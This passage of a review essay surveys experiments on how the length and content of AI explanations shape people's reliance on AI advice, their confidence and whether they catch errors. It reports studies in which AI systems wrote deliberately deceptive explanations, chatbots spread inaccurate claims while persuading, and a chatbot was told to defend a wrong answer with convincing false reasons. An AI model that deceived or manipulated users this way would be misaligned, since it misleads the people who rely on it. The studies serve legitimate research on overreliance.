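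Participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so agreement includes people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. The rise in agreement fits either persuasion or a length cue, since an explanation adds words as well as reasons. In interviews that Kim and colleagues held beforehand with 16 people, one said that the more explanation ChatGPT could give, the more they could rely on it. That person might have been describing either effect.

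Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which provides a better test. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. If they had gone only by length, they would have agreed equally often, so at least some people seem to have read closely enough to notice the contradictions.

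Even so, most people agreed with answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted. They may have skimmed the text, or read it without working out that 213 is only about half of 430. The comparison is also less reliable than the rest of the experiment, because the contradictions happened to occur in the explanations for three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less tempting even without the explanations. Checking how often people agreed with the same three answers when no explanation was given would show whether they did.

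### Deceptive reasons and invalid ones

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations that an AI had written to mislead. 589 people made 11,780 judgements about news headlines. The AI classified each headline as true or false, with an honest explanation, a deceptive one or none. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong classification alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also reports that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but gives about twice as many participants (1,192) and judgements (23,840).

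On the persuasion account, deception might work better because a dishonest writer can make up whatever would be most convincing instead of having to use the evidence that exists. But honest explanations may also have had less room to change people's beliefs. Someone who is already 70% sure that a true headline is true can become at most 30 points surer, whereas a deceptive explanation could lower her confidence by up to 70 points. Honest explanations would then look less persuasive even if their reasons were just as good.

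Danry and colleagues also found that people considered logically invalid explanations less credible, which reduced the effect of the deception. This is close to the test with weak reasons, and the result is what we would expect if readers judge the reasons they are given. People appear to have noticed when a conclusion did not follow from those reasons.

Readers can notice bad logic from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge to notice a false claim. A logical explanation can still defend a wrong answer if one of its facts is invented. Teaching people to spot invalid arguments, which Danry and colleagues recommend, would not protect them from this kind of explanation.

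### Arguments for and against an answer

If people overrely because they hear only one side, they should do better when they hear both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems whose answers participants would struggle to check. They showed high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

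The experiment had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full reasoning, and the third saw a summary of it in under 250 words. The fourth saw an explanation of up to 250 words that another model wrote afterwards to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, with up to 250 words for each side. The last column is the difference between the first two columns, which would be zero if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

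| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by just 3.8 points, and the full reasoning did not raise it. They also write that both increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups). They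 attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

The two-sided arguments look more promising. People who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer. They also accepted fewer answers of both kinds than people who saw the one-sided explanation, despite having up to twice as much text to read. If people simply took length as a sign that an answer was right, they would have accepted more. In the invented example, reading the case for B similarly makes the reader less sure of A.

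But all these differences are uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% in accepted wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the fall. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made four of these judgements and some people accept more answers than others. Even the clearest difference, the rise from 60.4% to 75.0% in accepted right answers among people who saw the full reasoning, is only a little over two standard errors.

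Comparing the full reasoning with its summary comes closest to testing the same advice at two lengths. The full reasoning for one calculus problem runs to several hundred words, including passages that express doubt about a step and recheck it. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 9 points more often, and wrong answers 3 points more often, than people who saw the summary. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The summary also leaves out steps and doubts, so even a clear difference would not show that length itself mattered.

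After judging each answer, people who saw the full reasoning rated whether it had helped them understand how the model reached that answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they said the reasoning had helped, compared with 35.6% when they said it had not. This suggests they were responding to the content of the reasoning, though they may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. They judged the answer correctly less often when they said the reasoning had helped (55.8%) than when they said it had not (66.7%).

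### Counting the claims

The largest experiments on how the amount of information affects persuasion are about political opinions, which have no right answers to measure reliance against. The researchers also told the chatbots to change people's minds, which ordinary advice is not meant to do. The experiments are still useful here because the researchers counted the claims in each conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. Presenting facts and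 evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Models tended to be more persuasive when given instructions that led them to make more fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more agreement. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

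The extra claims were often less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People who talked with the model when it was told to use facts therefore received roughly nine or more inaccurate claims, compared with about two under the other instructions, and were more likely to change their minds.

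The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion. They also told one model to make up information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. That was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

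None of this separates the effect of information from the effect of length, since a chatbot that makes 25 claims usually has to write more than one that makes 10. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message in the experiments, but a conversation lets people raise objections as well as giving them more to read.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to separating the two. They compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in conversations about ten British policy questions. The chatbots changed opinions more than the debaters did. In one condition, the researchers made the chatbots write at about the length and speed of a debater.

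| | Unrestricted chatbot | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Seconds before replying | Under 1 | 92 |
| Messages per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |

The restriction reduced the chatbots' effect on opinions by 4.2 points. The restricted chatbots were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the chatbot and studied their earlier conversations.

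This experiment shows that shorter, slower messages persuade less, but the restricted chatbot differed in three ways. It wrote about a fifth as many words, made about a third as many claims, and gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Any of these could account for the 4.2-point difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model and found that claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. This suggests that extra words do little unless they add information, as the persuasion account predicts. But the researchers did not randomly assign some people to wordy messages with few claims, so some other feature of the messages could explain the association. The same association would also appear if readers merely counted claims, and the researchers acknowledge that people may take the number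 of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is.

People's ratings of the conversations are mixed evidence for this view, which makes it hard to settle. They rated the unrestricted chatbot about 12 points higher than the restricted one on a 100-point scale, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. The gap in enjoyment was only about half as large. So people did notice the additional information. But the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

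The researchers also asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. Theories of persuasion predict that opinions formed by careful thought will last longer than those formed by simple cues. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The chatbots kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, so there is no sign that people had thought less carefully about the chatbots' longer messages. But the remaining human effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the two percentages are hard to compare.

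### The tests nobody has run

Neither these experiments nor the one by Steyvers and colleagues compared the same reasons with and without padding. The diet app study came closer by using placebic explanations, but only ten people saw them.

The experiments did not test recall either. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants could describe what had influenced them, including 19 who wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. In the 2025 political experiments, people whose opinions had changed wrote down why, and researchers could compare their reasons with the chatbot's claims. If people repeated specific claims, they must have read and understood them. But they had just finished the conversation, and may have used the claims to justify a change of mind that had another cause.

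### When plausibility is all there is

People who cannot check an answer may have to judge it by whether the explanation sounds plausible, which can be better than guessing. In the experiment with exam problems, people who saw the full reasoning judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% for those who saw only the answer. On problems that people said they could not solve, the figures were 59% and 47%. The numbers are small, but the reasoning seems to have helped even these people somewhat.

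How much a plausible explanation should change someone's mind depends on how often wrong answers come with one:

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (share of right answers with a plausible explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones come with plausible explanations, a plausible explanation doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if its wrong answers come with plausible explanations just as often as its right ones, the odds stay at 4 to 1. She may still be right to accept the answer, because the AI is usually right, but the explanation gives her no reason to be more confident in it.

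A reader who judges AI advice by whether its explanation is plausible will find it hard to learn from experience how often wrong answers come with plausible explanations. She accepts those answers and may never find out that they were wrong. The bad explanations she notices will mostly be implausible, so she will tend to overestimate how well plausibility separates right answers from wrong ones.

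People often have other options, such as asking the AI for the case against its answer or opening a source. Kim and colleagues' participants had links to sources for half of their questions, and the sources were mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still got the answer wrong. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so many of them could have used more than plausibility to judge the answers.

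## What happens to reading and error detection as advice gets longer

Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same answer, with 50 words of reasons for the first, 150 for the second and 500 for the third. The four accounts predict different reactions, and some of the predictions depend on what the extra words contain.

| Account | Reading time | Confidence | Acceptance | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
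| Length cue | Hardly changes | Rises | Rises for right and wrong answers | Fewer |
| Satisficing | Stops rising once readers have seen enough | Stops changing at the same point | Stops changing at the same point | Fewer if the error comes late in the text |
| Effort against reward | Falls if people give up checking | No clear prediction | Rises if checking takes longer | Fewer if checking takes longer, more if it gets quicker |
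| Persuasion | Rises in step with length | Rises with each plausible reason | Rises with each plausible reason | Fewer if the added reasons are plausible |

The best evidence on confidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence on reading and error detection. Reading time is especially useful for testing whether people go by a text's length or are persuaded by its reasons, because they can judge length at a glance but have to read the reasons.

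### Errors at three lengths

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Natalie Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP looked for an ideal length. Their 24 participants, who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology, read 15 texts that ChatGPT had written about items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. Each text gave a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the text was correct.

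One item contains the statement that a country that tries to dictate opinions by law cannot be called a democracy. The question is whether this statement assumes that free speech has not always been an important part of democracy. According to ChatGPT's analysis, the answer is no, because the statement is about the present and not about history. In seven of the 15 texts, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. For an item like this one, the analysis would support "no" but the conclusion would be "yes".

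The texts were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers split them by length into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong texts | 24.5% (12.7 to 42.2) | 54.2% (36.2 to 71.3) | 30.7% (16.9 to 49.1) |
| Accepted right texts | 71.5% (53.3 to 84.7) | 81.1% (72.2 to 87.6) | 79.5% (54.2 to 92.7) |

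People rejected wrong texts about as often as chance (50%) at medium length and less often at the other two lengths. With short texts, they accepted wrong texts (75.5%) slightly more often than right ones (71.5%). At medium length, they accepted 45.8% of wrong texts and 81.1% of right ones.

Friedman and colleagues had expected medium texts to work best, partly because an earlier study of note-taking had found that people learned more with a moderate amount of AI help than with a lot. Their prediction makes the result more believable than a pattern noticed only afterwards, but the result is still weak evidence for a best length.

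One reason is that each question had only one explanation, at whatever length ChatGPT produced, and the researchers sorted the explanations into thirds by length afterwards. The median explanation had 70 words, only 28 more than the shortest, so "short" and "medium" explanations were close in length.

The three groups also had only seven wrong texts between them, an average of two or three each. If the medium group contained two, and people rejected one of them 80% of the time and the other 28% of the time, the average would be 54%. So a single easy question could have produced the apparent advantage. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it can do little to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the text's length.

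The intervals for wrong texts also overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference. If we treat the estimates as independent, medium texts differ from short ones by about 2.3 standard errors and from long ones by about 1.8. The evidence that long texts are worse than medium ones is therefore weaker than the evidence that short texts are.

All of the errors were in the conclusion of the advice, so a reader could catch them by comparing the last line with the analysis above it. This limits what the experiment can show about longer advice, because length might affect that comparison differently from spotting a false fact or a bad step in the middle of a long explanation.

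The position of the errors gives some information about persuasion, because the analysis supported the right answer and the error came in the conclusion. A longer analysis generally gave readers more material against the wrong conclusion, so people who judged the reasons should have caught more errors in long texts than in short ones. Participants caught 31% of the errors in long texts and 25% in short ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In written comments, some participants said that the reasoning seemed fine until it switched at the end. Others trusted the steps and went along with the conclusion. They may have read until the text seemed sound and then stopped checking, as the satisficing account predicts, but the researchers did not measure reading time.

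Length might also make contradictions harder to find. Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves, but warn that contradictions may have little effect if a text is long or complex. The researchers searched for contradictions by comparing every pair of statements, which was practical because the texts had fewer than 180 words. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten statements to 435 for 30. Few readers will compare them all, and to notice a contradiction between two distant statements, they have to remember the first when they reach the second.

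### Acceptance that stops rising

*Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) tested a much wider range of lengths. Participants chose between routes with the help of an AI that explained its recommendations in Japanese. The explanations ran from 50 to 1,000 characters, or roughly 25 to 500 English words by the paper's own conversion.

In the first experiment, according to the abstract, explanations raised both trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but 300-character explanations raised them no more than 100-character ones. In the second, people accepted more recommendations when explanations had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50. Acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and length had no effect on trust ratings. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that beyond a threshold of about 100 characters, a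 longer explanation no longer affects whether people accept the advice.

The threshold may be less sharp than that. The abstract reports no difference between 50 and 100 characters, but acceptance may have risen gradually up to 300 characters in steps too small to detect one at a time. The abstract also omits the number of participants and the size of the differences, so it is hard to judge how large a further rise the experiment could have missed.

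Still, if people simply used length as a cue, 1,000 characters should persuade more of them than 100. Defenders of the length-cue account could reply that people only check whether an explanation looks long enough, and that 100 characters are enough for a choice of route. Satisficing predicts the levelling off more directly, since text that people never reach cannot affect them. The persuasion account could also explain it if the longer explanations contained no better reasons than the shorter ones. Choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, so the experiment does not show whether people catch errors.

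More explanation can even lower acceptance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 programmers to accept or reject real changes to a Python program after an AI recommended what to do. In one condition they saw only the recommendation, in another they also saw the AI's review comments, and in the last they saw the comments and short notes on the relevant lines of code.

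| Shown with the recommendation | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.67% |
| Review comments | 89.22% |
| Review comments and notes on the code | 77.45% |

People trusted the AI most when they saw the fullest explanation (3.99 out of 5), but they agreed with it less often than when they saw only the comments. In the route experiment, by contrast, length affected acceptance but not trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that more explanation may have made programmers question the recommendations more. The result also fits the view that people weigh effort against reward, because the notes pointed to specific lines of code, which would have made the advice easier to check.

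The percentages suggest that each person judged three changes in each condition, or 102 judgements per condition. The drop from 89% to 77% would then be a difference of 12 judgements, a little over two standard errors. Agreement rates also don't show whether people were right to disagree. The extra time people took with the fullest explanation was too small to distinguish from chance, so there is no clear sign that they read more carefully.

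### How much of the text people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting an explanation. They had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, and changed their plans when the data showed otherwise. Their analysis is therefore exploratory, so the results are less certain than if they had predicted them.

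The 283 people in the analysis predicted which university students in Portugal would drop out, using data such as grades and unpaid tuition. For each of 15 cases, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. Some saw no explanation of the prediction. The rest saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlighting on the data table, a bar chart or text. The three formats contained the same kind of information.

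| Explanation | People | Time on the second answer, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, relative to no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 74 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.6) | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.9) | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 74 | 4.0 (2.7 to 5.9) | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

People took about four times as long to give their second answer when they had an explanation to read, so many of them must have read some of it. This counts against the simplest version of the length cue, in which people need only glance at the text. But in 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice, although this figure seems to include people who had no explanation to read.

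A hidden test also suggested that people were skipping text. In one case, the explanation included an instruction to choose a plainly wrong answer that the AI had advised against. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed to follow the instruction. Some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI always agreed with the person's first answer. The result is therefore evidence that people skip explanations for what they already believe, but it is little evidence of what they do when the AI contradicts them.

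People's reading times suggest that they were more careful when the AI disagreed with them. They spent only 54% as long on the second answer when the AI agreed as when it disagreed. Satisficing predicts this, because someone whose own answer matches the AI's is likely to feel sure enough to stop. It also fits the effort-reward account, since checking is less likely to change the answer when the two agree.

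The text was the most persuasive format even though it gave the same kind of information as the highlighting. People may have taken its greater length as a sign of quality, or understood the reasons better in words. Those who spent longer on the second answer were slightly more likely to switch, but that difference could be chance, so it isn't clear that careful reading explains why some people changed their minds.

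The comparison is less reliable for two reasons. First, the bar charts and texts came from a second round of data collection with a different AI model, so the model or its particular errors may account for part of the difference. Second, the odds of switching are for people without experience of AI. For people with experience, the published figures imply a ratio of only about 1.8 for text.

The longer formats did not clearly help people catch errors either. Across all formats, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Among people without experience of AI who saw a text, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People who took under two seconds over their second answer were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because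 harder cases took longer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people also took longer to decide when a language model's explanation was persuasive, and their times varied more. They relied more on the AI's predictions but were no more accurate on average. Compared with people who saw only the AI's prediction or a neutral explanation, fewer of them outperformed the AI. The researchers varied how persuasive the explanations were, not how long they were.

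### Where readers look

The total time people spend on a text does not show which parts they read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where 59 online workers were looking while they asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The researchers also recorded the position of the mouse about ten times a second.

On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They quickly reached the end of short answers and then went back over what they had read. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly. Some of this is expected, because someone who reads at a steady pace needs more of the session to finish a longer text. People also read in very different ways. Some went steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back,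 and some barely read the answer.

The study probably understates how often people skip text. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and Chang and colleagues excluded those whose recordings showed that they spent too little time looking at the answers or viewed too few characters. Participants also had to write a summary afterwards, which gave them a reason to read.

If people pay less attention to the later parts of a text, they should miss more errors there, as the satisficing account predicts. Chang and colleagues could not test this because they did not plant any errors. The final line may be an exception, since someone who skips most of an explanation might still look for the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues planted all of their errors in the conclusion.

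### A paragraph on a watch

Even a paragraph is long on a very small screen. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) showed 44 people first-person videos of everyday activities. A picture of a smartwatch then displayed an AI's suggestion for what to do next, such as opening a playlist for a run. Participants imagined they were the person in the video and accepted or dismissed the suggestion.

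Each person tried four designs. One gave no explanation, and another gave a scrollable paragraph. A third, structured design replaced the paragraph with four labelled icons for the person's goal, activity and location, and the object they were using. The last design showed the icons automatically only when the AI was unsure, and otherwise hid them behind a button.

| Compared with no explanation | Paragraph | Icons always shown |
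|---|---|---|
| Extra time before deciding | 4.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Change in acceptance | About −0.4 points | +6.8 points |
| Change in trust (seven-point scale) | +0.41 | +0.45 |

The paragraph took longer to read than the icons and raised trust about as much, but it barely changed how many suggestions people accepted. People accepted more suggestions with the icons than with the paragraph or no explanation, though both differences were significant only at the p < 0.05 level. They also reported less mental effort when reading the icons.

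If people took length as a reason to trust advice, they would have trusted the longer paragraph more than the icons. The icons may have looked more professional, or people may have found them easy to read and taken that as a good sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with icons had less time to overthink. They warn that the resulting trust may be "superficial trust based on simplicity rather than understanding".

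The icons did not seem to give people the explanation they wanted. Participants were somewhat less satisfied with them than with the paragraph (by 0.5 points out of 7, p = 0.053), and 23 of the 44 found the icons or the connections between them hard to understand. Letting a watch open a suggested app carries little risk. The acceptance rates combine good and bad suggestions, so the extra acceptances may have been sensible or careless.

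The kind of text can matter more than the amount in other settings too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers, 70% of which were right, with the help of a PDF, retrieved passages or text from a language model. They trusted the answering AI most when they had the language model's text. They trusted it about equally with the PDF and with the passages, although a PDF usually contains much more to read. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers.

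### Copying whole paragraphs

People who use a chatbot to write something can adopt its text without deciding whether they agree with it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each exercise:

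- ranking 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert
- summarizing a 700-word scientific article
- planning a trip to Copenhagen

For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers measured overreliance by counting how many of the chatbot's errors remained in the final text, out of a possible 11 in the summary and 20 in the trip plan. For the ranking, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

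In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and pasted long passages. One wrote that "after a rough review" the chatbot's summary seemed basically consistent with the article. People with low overreliance tended to read the article first and make small, specific changes.

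These habits look like satisficing, since people accepted a long text after only a rough check. They could also reflect a decision to save effort under a time limit. Part of the link between copying and overreliance is mechanical, because someone who pastes more of a flawed text will usually end up with more errors, however carefully they read it. Liu and colleagues did not vary the length of the chatbot's answers or assign people to copy more or less, so the study cannot show that long answers caused the copying.

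In the survival exercise, a group of nine people with high overreliance behaved differently. They paused, asked the chatbot about answers they doubted, and then accepted them. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to keep to its wrong ranking and give convincing false reasons for it, so each question produced more text in favour of the same wrong answer.

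These nine people noticed a possible error and tried to check it, but their only source was the chatbot that had made it. This matches the persuasion account and suggests that longer advice can mislead engaged readers as well as people who skim.

### Which predictions survive

More text did not always lead to more acceptance. Acceptance levelled off in the route experiment, seemed to fall with the fullest explanations in code review, and was lower for a paragraph than for icons on a watch. Satisficing best explains the levelling off and the brief reading times, but it predicts a fall in acceptance only if people read something that makes them doubt the advice.

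The simplest versions of the other accounts do not fit all the results either. Readers spend more time on longer text, which they would not need to do if they judged it only by its length. But many do not read all of it, so the persuasion account can at best describe some readers or the parts of the text they read. The effort-reward account is compatible with most of the results, but mainly because none of these experiments measured how long people took to check the advice.

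What counts as long also differs between the experiments. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2's long explanations had a median of 64 words, which is below the median for all of Friedman and colleagues' texts. Nearly all of Friedman and colleagues' texts were longer than Maehigashi and Yamada's threshold of about 50 English words. If that threshold applied to every task, length should have made little difference in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, but the medium texts appeared to do better.

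The two results can both be true, because people can accept short and long texts equally often but differ in how well they detect errors in them. If half the texts were right and half were wrong, Friedman and colleagues' estimates imply that people would accept 73.5% of short texts and 74.4% of long ones, so an experiment that recorded only acceptance would find almost no difference. But people accepted wrong short texts slightly more often than right ones, while they accepted right long texts about 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

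The use of different measures is a wider problem in this research. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. Nearly all measured reliance, but the review classified only six as examining whether people checked the advice and two as examining whether they doubted it. The review does not list answer length among the features that prompt people to check.

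The effect of longer advice can depend on the task as well as on the measure. Extra words can help a programmer find an error, because the programmer can test a suspicious line of code. Someone choosing a route may have nothing to test, so extra words can give them only more reasons to agree. The longest explanations in the route experiment correspond to about 500 English words, so these results are weak evidence about reports of several thousand words. Readers are likely to skip more of a report that long, and a contradiction can be pages away from the statement it contradicts.

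## Who adopts advice, who ignores it and who checks it

An experiment can find that longer explanations have no average effect even if they change what every participant does. For example, people might accept 50% of an AI's answers when the explanations are short. If longer explanations raise acceptance by 10 percentage points for half of these people and lower it by 10 points for the other half, the average is still 50%.

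The two halves might be different kinds of people, such as those who like to think a problem through and those who don't. They might also be similar people in different situations. Perhaps one half already knew the answer and would have reacted the other way to a question on another subject. A developer could give each user the length that suits her if the cause is a stable trait, but if the cause is the situation, the best length for the same user changes from question to question.

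Each account suggests both traits and situations that should matter.

| Account | Trait | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Length cue | Dislike of hard thinking | Low stakes, or too little knowledge to judge the content |
| Satisficing | Being content with less certainty | Confidence in one's own answer, trust in the AI |
| Effort against reward | Finding thought less tiring | How long checking takes, what a right answer is worth |
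| Persuasion | Willingness to read to the end | Which reasons the AI gives, what the reader already knows |

Satisficing can explain why people behave differently without assuming that their traits differ, since Ana, Beth and Carla behaved differently while following the same stopping rule. On the persuasion account, a one-sided explanation could even be more misleading for people who like to think than for people who skim, because those who like to think read more of it.

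### People who enjoy thinking

Researchers have studied need for cognition more than any other trait. It is a personality measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, introduced by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty in 1982. People rate how well statements describe them, for example that they prefer complex problems to simple ones. The questionnaire measures motivation, not ability, so a high scorer can still be bad at a task.

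In fields such as advertising and health communication, high scorers tend to look for more information and process it more deeply. Low scorers more often rely on surface features, such as how famous a source is. We might therefore expect high scorers to pay less attention to the length of AI advice and to catch more of its errors.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos looked for such a difference in their experiment on cognitive forcing. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. When the simulated AI was wrong, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, while others used an interface meant to make them think first. The researchers split participants into halves by their need for cognition. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the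 AI was wrong.

| | High scorers, advice at once | High scorers, cognitive forcing | Low scorers, advice at once | Low scorers, cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing helped high scorers more than low scorers. Overreliance fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 points among low scorers, and only the first drop was statistically significant. But they tested the two halves separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't show that the halves differ. The two drops differ by 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 11. Both halves also became much better at finding the right ingredient.

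When the advice appeared at once, high scorers followed the AI's wrong suggestion more often than low scorers did. They may have read the explanation and found it convincing, which would fit the persuasion account. But low scorers picked other wrong ingredients more than twice as often as high scorers, so they were not more careful. Some of them may have paid little attention to either the meal or the AI.

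Other experiments have mostly found no difference. Cau and Spano (2025) review several of them in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. They report that Vasconcelos et al. found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance in hard mazes. The mazes may have been so hard that even people who enjoy thinking relied on the AI.

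The same review describes a 2019 experiment with results like those in the invented example above. Explanations of song recommendations made people who scored low on need for cognition more confident in the playlists they put together, and high scorers less confident. In a follow-up a year later, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. People had to open the explanations themselves in the first experiment, but the follow-up always displayed them.

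In their own experiment, Cau and Spano had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications, in most cases with an AI's prediction and some form of explanation. High and low scorers were about equally accurate and found the task about equally hard. High scorers' odds of a right decision were 1.03 times those of low scorers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25, so a large difference is unlikely. Both groups also ranked the AI's explanation as more important than its prediction, though the researchers had expected low scorers to do the opposite.

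Need for cognition did not predict reliance among professionals either. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from definitely benign to definitely malignant, both before and after seeing an AI's rating. Need for cognition was unrelated to how much they trusted the AI (P = .50) or how far they moved towards its rating (P = .60). Dermatologists who generally trusted technology trusted this system more and followed it more.

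This experiment provides little evidence about length, because the advice was only a mark on the scale, with no argument for people who enjoy working through one. Küper and colleagues had planned to test all the characteristics in a single statistical model, but it did not fit the data, so they tested each one separately.

### Long and short advice about weight

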